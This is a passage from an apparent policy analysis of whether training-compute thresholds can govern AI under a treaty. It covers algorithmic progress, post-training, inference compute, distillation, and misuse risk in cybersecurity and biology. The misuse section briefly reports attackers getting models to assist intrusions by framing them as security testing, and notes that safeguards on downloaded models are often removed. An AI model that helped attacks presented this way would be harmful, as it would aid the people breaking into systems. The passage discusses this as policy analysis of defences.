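If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a hundredfold reduction takes log 100 / log 3, or 4.2 years. At sixfold a year, it takes log 100 / log 6, or 2.6 years.

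In under three years, a sixfold yearly gain would shrink the run from 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days to 1,000 chips for a month, which satellites could not reliably detect. After five years, 16 chips could complete it in a little over three weeks. Nobody has good grounds for projecting a constant rate that far, but even at the slowest rate in the table, a treaty would have to revise its threshold several times in a decade.

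### Whether the gains depend on scale

These calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption and found it false for the most important improvements.

They first removed modern improvements, such as newer optimisers (the procedures that adjust the parameters), from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Because their effects overlapped, the combined saving was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying the separate savings. With generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

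The missing gains seem to come mostly from the Transformer, the network design that replaced an older one called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. In terms of the scaling law, the Transformer has a larger α. If the old exponent is α₁ and the new one α₂, the factor by which the new design reduces compute grows in proportion to

C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

A new algorithm's compute saving is the same at every scale if its scaling exponent equals the old algorithm's, and grows with compute if its exponent is larger. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to typical 2023 training runs, of about 10^22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold saving.

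A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data also helped large runs more than small ones. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Those gains total 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only twentyfold.

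The extrapolation is long, since the Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to the exponent for the LSTM, which few researchers have studied at scale, and the analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, the analysis casts doubt on the idea that algorithms progress at a single natural rate. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models that all use one recent design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage over it is a constant factor of two.

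A low cap is unlikely to help a treaty much with this problem, even though small runs benefit less from better algorithms. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is nearly a hundred times larger than the 2023 runs for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain in the thousands. The very slow progress they describe occurs at scales far too small to concern a treaty.

A cap might instead slow the search for better algorithms. If the most valuable ideas only work well in large runs, researchers limited to small runs would struggle to recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that hardware restrictions would probably not stop improvements that work at any scale, but could affect those that need a lot of compute, which have often been the biggest.

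In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Researchers could still have developed half of them under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap on operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

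The two findings can both be true because Barnett counts improvements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure their size, and a few large ones could be in the half that a cap would have blocked. Barnett also finds that the compute used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations has been doubling every year, so future discoveries may need more compute than past ones did. An idea found with little compute may still help only in a large training run. Researchers under a cap could accumulate such ideas for years without being able to use them, which would add to the jump in capability if the cap ever ended.

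### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much compute the best models took because laboratories kept the figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave part of the answer through Kaplan and McCandlish, who had helped describe the scaling law in 2020 before co-founding the company.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Outside estimates were typically too high. Kaplan said the reason was that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, so training compute has become a poor indicator of what a model can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also thinks that as AI research becomes more productive,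 a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

That is the threshold in California's law. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes, based on McCandlish's clarification, that the Anthropic totals include post-training, so the shortfall isn't due to a narrow way of counting.

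McCandlish thinks a rule based only on 10^26 operations can miss highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called that number a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside. Anthropic therefore has no obvious motive to understate its compute.

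The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute and replied to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 operations and that several of its mid-sized Opus models did not. He had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but he now guesses that they used about half as much hardware and the slower 16-bit arithmetic. A careful outsider could thus be wrong by a factor of several about publicly sold models, and a good part of the error here came from the number format.

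Nesov also doubts that the news is as bad for treaties as backslashN fears. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods from later in 2026 cut that by a factor of about three, an equivalent model would still take about 10^26 today. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Whether a threshold can cover dangerous models depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and those may not be the capabilities of a typical Claude model.

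### Why compute still matters to developers

Kaplan added, however, that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories need it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning, even if no single training run is enormous.

A final training run can be a small part of a laboratory's computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, that quarter's spending would pay for about 140 such runs. Much of the money goes to serving customers, so this figure greatly overstates what is available for research.

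The case for controlling compute has held up better than the case for measuring a single training run. Losing most of its chips would make a developer fall behind, whatever the size of its largest model, whereas a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP might hardly affect it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their compute among different uses, as one of three indicators.

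### When AI does the research

Another of those indicators is the share of AI research that AI performs. By its own estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

This matters to a threshold because every rate discussed so far comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. The formula for effective compute treats g as a constant, but g depends on research effort, which may be about to grow. If g changes from year to year, the total gain is the product of the yearly gains. Three years of threefold gains give a factor of 27, which reduces a requirement of 10^26 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^24. If the gain instead doubled each year, from three to six to twelve, the factor would be 216 and the requirement would fall to 4.6 × 10^23, below the cap in the MIRI draft. The doubling is only an illustration,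 since nobody knows how g will respond to more research effort.

The people closest to the work expect progress to speed up somewhat. McCandlish said this could happen as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which might be an early sign of this speedup or might have other causes, such as larger runs.

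The main reason to expect less from AI systems that do research is that they would need compute for their experiments too. A laboratory could run thousands of copies of a model that proposes ideas and still have to wait for chips to test them. If the best ideas show their advantage only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, testing would remain a bottleneck however easy it became to generate ideas. But Barnett's results suggest that plenty of useful work could still be done at scales that no proposed treaty would forbid.

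### Ranking developers at a given date

Compute can still help to show who is ahead at a particular time, even though a fixed number of operations no longer marks a fixed capability. If two developers use equally good methods in the same year, the factor g^t is the same for both, so the one with ten times the training compute has ten times the effective compute, whether in 2023 or 2030. Scale-dependent improvements would widen the gap, because larger runs gain more from the same algorithm.

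Ranking developers by training compute fails when their methods differ. If one laboratory is three times as efficient as another, it can match its rival's model with a third of the compute, and an inspector who saw only the totals would wrongly rank its model lower. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which suggests that such differences exist among the leading companies, although none of them can see the others' figures. Ranking works best when the differences in compute are very large, as between a frontier laboratory and a university, and worst between close rivals.

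A binding cap would further weaken the link between compute and capability. Today, the amount of compute developers choose to use for a training run reveals something about their position. Under a cap, every serious developer would train up to the limit, so their compute totals would be identical and any difference in capability would come from factors the treaty didn't count.

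## Capability gained after or outside the main training run

A better algorithm gets more capability from each operation that a treaty counts. A developer can also gain capability from computation that the treaty's threshold might not count, either because it happens after the main training run or because someone did it earlier to train a different model.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four gaps in the American and European rules: further training of a finished model, using one model to train another, enlarging a trained model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. They estimate how much training compute each could save, but warn that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

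How much goes uncounted depends on whether a threshold covers pretraining only or is cumulative, meaning that it adds the later stages of training.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

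These stages used to take little compute and add a lot of capability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to the number of operations. At those rates, a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while a cumulative count of its training compute would be 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

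The clearest recent evidence comes from the figures that Kaplan published in December 2026. They set pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect, beside each finished model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 reports these values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
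| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, so the Claude losses can't be compared with those of the OpenAI models in the lower rows. The three Claude models had nearly the same loss, but the last scored about 10 points higher than the first. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking the two by pretraining would give the wrong order.

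Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

The table doesn't show how many operations the later training took, so we can't tell from it whether a cumulative threshold would have caught the gain. Some of the improvement probably came from better training tasks and methods, which are a form of algorithmic progress. Some of it came from extra compute at the time of use, because o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer. The figures do show that a rule concerned only with pretraining would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as about equally capable.

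The timing of the wider speedup also suggests that reinforcement learning was responsible, though less conclusively. A separate analysis by Epoch AI finds that its best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, but it dates the change to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread, the blogger points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people credit that second speedup to AI agents that help write code, but the blogger suspects that Anthropic benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning.

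If that is right, a party to a treaty could double its rate of progress by adopting a training method its rival already had, without a larger pretraining run. A threshold that counted only pretraining compute would not capture this change.

A cumulative threshold would count the reinforcement learning, but the parties would have to agree on how to count it, because much of the computation goes into writing attempts. By the reasoning behind the usual six-operation formula, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, and about six more to learn from that token. If the developer trains the model on only one attempt in ten, the model performs 20 operations writing attempts for every 6 learning from them, so a rule that counted only the learning would miss more than three-quarters of the total. Writing attempts also uses chips in much the same way as answering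 customers, so an inspector could mistake one for the other.

### Inference compute

A finished model can perform better if its user lets it compute for longer. It may reason through more steps, check its work and correct mistakes, or make several separate attempts. None of this changes the model's parameters, so the extra compute doesn't count toward either a pretraining-only or a cumulative threshold.

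The UK's AISI measured the effect in 2026 by running the same models with different token budgets, which limit how much text an agent can process and write on one task. It tested the models on cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare, and tracked how their success rate, their reliability and the difficulty of the tasks they could manage changed as the budget grew.

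The researchers estimated each model's 80% time horizon on the cybersecurity tasks. This is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would take about 13 months of new models to achieve the same sevenfold gain.

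Models could complete some tasks only with a large token budget. About 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance in software engineering by about 25%, and a smaller budget increase improved performance on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%.

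Extra compute doesn't help with every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are greatest where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or testing an exploit, and small where feedback is weak. The cybersecurity result therefore isn't evidence of a sevenfold improvement in general, though cybersecurity is one of the fields that worries governments most.

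The number of operations involved is tiny compared with training. Take the 400-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier, which needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Processing 50 million tokens takes roughly

2 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about a millionth of the training total. A single H100 chip could do it in a little over a day at 40% utilisation, though utilisation is often lower when generating text. The estimate is for a hypothetical model because the sizes of the models AISI tested are not public.

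Developers can also use more inference compute to make up for less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. On the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 FLOP on some tasks if its users paid far more per answer.

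The cost of heavy inference limits how far it can undermine a training-compute threshold. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time the model is used, so heavy inference suits a few valuable tasks better than a service with millions of users. A state with one important objective might well find the expense worthwhile. Only a limit on chips, or on what their owners may run, would restrict this kind of use, and it would also affect ordinary commercial services.

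The first two routes also reinforce each other. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same increase in tokens. The past year's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Two models that perform similarly with a small token budget may therefore perform very differently with a larger one.

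### Distillation

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods, in which an existing model guides a new one, can cut training compute by up to about tenfold.

The result of the count depends almost entirely on which operations the rule includes. Suppose the same 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a student with 8 billion parameters:

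| Operations counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Training the student and writing the text | 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Both of these and training the teacher | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

A rule that counts only pretraining gives the first total, which is a small fraction of the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. A cumulative rule that also counts the production of artificial training data gives the second, which is just below the cap. To reach the third, which is well above both the cap and the European threshold, the parties must add the teacher model's training compute to the total for every student model it helps to train.

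None of the three is obviously right. Ignoring the teacher's compute makes the threshold easy to evade. Counting all of it would treat the student as if it had the teacher's abilities, and a cap would then outlaw very weak models along with strong ones. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compromise for the American and European laws, which is to multiply the student's training compute by up to ten to account for the compute saved by learning from a teacher. With the full adjustment, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25. A single factor can't be accurate for every student, since the benefit depends on the teacher and on how much the student learns from it.

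Distillation poses an extra difficulty for a treaty because the teacher and student models may be in different countries. Many kinds of distillation require only the teacher's answers, which the student's developer can buy as a customer. Inspectors with a complete record of every chip in the student's country could still have no record of the operations that made the student capable.

### Building on an existing model

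A developer can also start from a model's parameters instead of its outputs. It can continue training the model on new data, or add parameters and then train the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos call the second method model expansion and estimate that it saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, one developer could train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another could add 6 × 10^24 of further training. Neither run would exceed the cap, but together they would total 1.2 × 10^25. A threshold on pretraining alone would count only the first run. A cumulative threshold would reveal the violation only if it added up all the compute used on the model, rather than counting each developer's share separately.

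Pistillo and Villalobos found that Biden's executive order didn't make clear whether to add the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, explicitly said that fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would create a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less compute would have remained a derivative of the original.

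A treaty would need a similar way to trace a model's ancestry, but compute is less help here than elsewhere. Inspectors can use chips and power meters to tell how much work a data centre did this month, but not whether that work began with random numbers or with a model that someone else had spent 10^25 FLOP on. To find out, they would have to examine the developer's files, which the developer may have altered. Ansari found no independent check for hidden distillation or fine-tuning in any existing rules, so a treaty would have no example to follow.

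Models that existed before a treaty make the problem harder, because their training compute has already been used and many can be downloaded. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower cap on further training, which restricts what people can add to these models, but anyone who already has a capable model keeps it.

### Pretraining-only or cumulative counting

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute. They cited scaling research, the burden of recounting, and the small amount of compute used in fine-tuning. The only large exception they knew of to the last point was Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining. The EU instead counts compute cumulatively, under Article 51 of the AI Act and the explanatory Recital 111.

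When fine-tuning added 1% to a model's training compute, counting it rarely changed which models crossed a threshold. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would reach only 9.09 × 10^25 with fine-tuning included, still below 10^26. If reinforcement learning adds half as much again, the total is 1.35 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold only if the later stages count. The main reason to think that leaving out these stages would do little harm was that they were small, which is no longer true now that reinforcement learning has grown.

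Capability gained after or outside pretraining has also weakened the argument for compute thresholds from scaling research. Pretraining compute still predicts pretraining loss, but Kaplan's figures show that finished models with the same loss can have very different abilities. A few months before OpenAI released o1-preview, Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pretraining might one day matter less, but they expected any such change to be gradual.

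They still proposed that regulators account for post-training when choosing the threshold and test the improved model rather than the raw one. This is workable for a threshold that triggers testing, because the tests can reveal capability that the compute figure missed. A cap has no later test, so negotiators would have to predict how much future post-training will add and lower the limit accordingly. In Kaplan's table, that addition grew by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, models released less than a year apart.

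Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, and that they might even move ordinary text prediction into the later stage. Pistillo and Villalobos observe that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the data and the effects. A treaty that counted only one of them would therefore depend on a boundary that developers could redraw.

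Heim and Koessler's concern about the burden of recounting is still valid, since thousands of companies adapt models in minor ways. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that American regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because a statistically significant performance improvement, of about 2%, had appeared once fine-tuning reached 14.4%. The 15% limit would have to apply to the sum of all rounds, because otherwise five rounds of 14% each would add 70% without any of them counting.

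The case for counting compute cumulatively under a treaty cap is now much stronger than the case against it. The main weakness of a cumulative count is that it gives every operation the same weight. If a small amount of reinforcement learning adds as much capability as a large amount of pretraining, the total will rise only slightly while the model improves a great deal. Nobody has a reliable way to convert between the two, and the 5- to 20-fold estimates from 2023 predate the first reasoning models.

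Cumulative counting also reduces the advance warning that makes compute attractive for a cap. A developer can estimate the compute for a pretraining run before it starts, but may continue reinforcement learning for months and decide along the way how much more to do. Inspectors would have to keep a running total for each model and check that training stops at the limit, even if the developer keeps using the same chips to serve customers.

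## Whether a threshold limits misuse

A treaty's threshold can help against misuse only if dangerous capabilities appear first in models above it, whichever operations the treaty counts. They usually do, because the developers with the largest training runs tend to have the most capable models, and have them before criminals or terrorists can get anything comparable. A compute threshold identifies those developers before they start training, so governments can use the time before others catch up to test the models, require safeguards and prepare defences.

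On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built. The NCSC attributed the new risk to progress in frontier models. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test was a practice network called Zero Energy, with no planted flaw for the models to find.

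### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the leaders have a head start and why it doesn't last. Their model converts money into AI performance in two steps:

operations = f_h(dollars)

performance = f_a(operations)

The first function depends on the price and speed of chips, and the second on the quality of the algorithms. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

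A given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets advance too (the performance effect). Suppose a frontier company is the first to train a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Some years later a medium-sized firm can afford to train one as good, and eventually an individual can. By then the frontier company has much stronger models, which it can use to find and fix the flaws that the weaker models would exploit.

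The access effect can be fast. If the number of operations a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 4.2-fold a year. Training a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Matching its performance three years later would cost about $900,000, or about $115,000 if algorithms became six times as efficient each year. Cheaper chips let more people afford a run just below the threshold, though they don't change the number of operations a model needs.

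Stronger models don't always help defenders. In some fields, others catch up as the leaders approach a ceiling beyond which better performance is impossible or useless. Other fields favour attackers. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model.

The head start also depends on letting the leading developers go first. Under a trigger, they train the model, testers look for dangerous capabilities, and defenders have until others catch up to prepare. A binding cap prevents such a capability from appearing until better algorithms bring it within the limit. Anyone with those algorithms who can afford a run at the cap can then train such a model, and nobody has studied one in advance. A cap therefore delays dangerous capabilities but gives defenders less warning before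 they spread. Some proposals include an exception for a closely supervised research project, which would restore part of that warning.

### How long the protection lasts

An attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, and algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train one. At the rates given earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in one to three years, so a threshold fixed in FLOP protects against misuse only for a limited time.

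In practice the delay can be much shorter, because attackers don't have to train anything. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief copies them, restricting training can't get them back.

A 2026 commentary on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes how quickly a free model can approach the closed ones. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable parameters, came out in late January. An independent evaluation found it competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both at most two months old, on structured cybersecurity tasks. Kimi was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that matter most for a new attack.

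### What attackers used in 2026

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

The tool attracting the most attention is ARTEX, which the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes. A developer released it for free in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. ARTEX turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands, using whichever AI model the user connects. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers broke into financial institutions and stole personal information about some 67,000 people.

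ARTEX users can connect Claude or GPT models, but the attackers mostly used Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this choice to the models' capability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails when a user presents an attack as security testing. The developer took ARTEX down in October, but copies were already circulating. A government that ordered a company to withdraw published model parameters would have the same problem.

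These attackers chose cheap models over the strongest ones, so a limit on the next generation of frontier models would have done little to stop them. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on its published figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. If the Flash models took a similar amount, they would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 could have prevented DeepSeek from training them, but only if it had already been in force.

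The attacks are weaker evidence about whether a threshold could limit more serious dangers. The NCSC says that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Whether a threshold could delay a new capability, such as the one that solved Zero Energy, is a separate question. Incident reports also can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

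Defenders also use AI. In an earlier article, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single software update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But fixes protect only the organisations that install them. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

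### A separate threshold for biology

General compute thresholds work poorly for biology because some of the models that worry biosecurity experts are small. Chatbots might help novices carry out known procedures. Specialised design tools could help skilled people develop biological agents more dangerous than natural ones, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, described in comments to the US government as raising the "ceiling" of harm. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that design tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a different policy.

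AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. A single H100 chip could perform that many operations in three days at 40% utilisation.

Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, in an attempt to account for smaller models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model above that threshold, though more than a dozen were within a factor of ten of it. The one above it was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. The American order was unlikely to reach a Chinese model, but a treaty might. However, xTrimoPGLM-100B's developers used only 768 chips for about five months, and satellites can't reliably detect a cluster that small. A training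 run at the threshold would take 32 H100s about 90 days, and the chips would cost roughly $1 million.

The lower threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens. Its developer could include all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in the main databases, and they would still be a minority of its data. The higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP would apply, so the developer would not have to report the model, even if it was better at biology than the small models that had to be reported.

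A more basic difficulty is that compute may not predict capability well in biology. For this reason, Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a biological threshold made sense. They thought one was more plausible for large models of biological sequences than for narrow tools, whose abilities depend much more on the quality of their data.

Later evidence strengthens their doubts. Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* covers 1,196 models and concludes that the supply and quality of data seem to limit progress more than compute does. Compute may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse. Epoch AI has training-compute figures for only a small subset of the models. Those figures range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, so almost all of the models in that subset fall below even the MIRI draft's cap. Universities built most of the models in the database. Apart from frontier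 language models, only 1.4% have any documented safeguards.

*AI and Biosecurity* (2024), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposes two tests for deciding which biological models need oversight. One is a very large amount of compute, such as more than 10^26 operations, used on very large quantities of biological data. The other is a smaller amount of compute used on especially sensitive data that isn't widely available. The second test suits small models better, because a developer who can easily afford the chips may still be unable to get the data. But it would be much harder to verify under a treaty, because inspectors would need to know what data a developer had used, and they can't learn that by counting chips.

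### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Even a model that does well on biology tests may not help people cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. For eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

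Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. However, more people succeeded with AI than without it on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and those in the AI group who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

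So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The novices also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

The trial suggests that a threshold meant to keep chatbots from teaching virology to novices would have had a modest benefit in mid-2025. It can't show where the threshold should be, because the AI group had access to frontier models and no group used weaker ones. It also doesn't cover trained biologists or the stronger models released since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

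The novices also had to do the work by hand, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A cyberattack has no such manual stage, since an AI agent can carry out much of it directly. The same rise in general capability may therefore cause harm sooner in cybersecurity than in biology, but a single compute threshold sets the same limit for both.

### What a threshold adds to other defences

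Other measures act on misuse more directly. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, access controls limit who can use it, and weight security keeps thieves from copying its parameters. But each of these measures can fail. People who download a model can often remove its safeguards, illegal resellers get attackers past access controls, and the developer loses its head start if someone steals the parameters.

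A threshold doesn't correct these weaknesses, but it can ensure the protections are ready in time. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, a treaty could require them to secure a large model before training starts and test it before anyone outside the company uses it. The reporting duties in Biden's order worked partly this way.

For limiting misuse, the most valuable requirement to attach to a threshold would probably be a rule on publishing model parameters. Suppose developers couldn't publish the parameters of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP until tests had shown that publication was acceptably safe. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a run of 10^26 FLOP, there would be no freely downloadable version until someone could produce the capability with a tenth of the compute. That would take one to three years, whereas Kimi 2.5 was two months or less behind its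 closed rivals. Theft or distillation could shorten the delay.

A rule on publication would need wide participation. The FBI's findings suggest that attackers will use cheap, unguarded models from any country, so an American rule would achieve little if Chinese developers continued to release comparable models. This is the best reason for a government concerned only with misuse to want a treaty as well as its own laws.

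Once models with a dangerous capability can be trained with less compute than the threshold, governments need defences that work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In cybersecurity, organisations can repair known weaknesses and expose fewer systems to the internet. These defences take time to put in place. A threshold can provide some of that time for capabilities that appear first in very large models, but almost none for specialised biological models, most of which never exceeded the threshold.

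## Whether a threshold prevents loss of control

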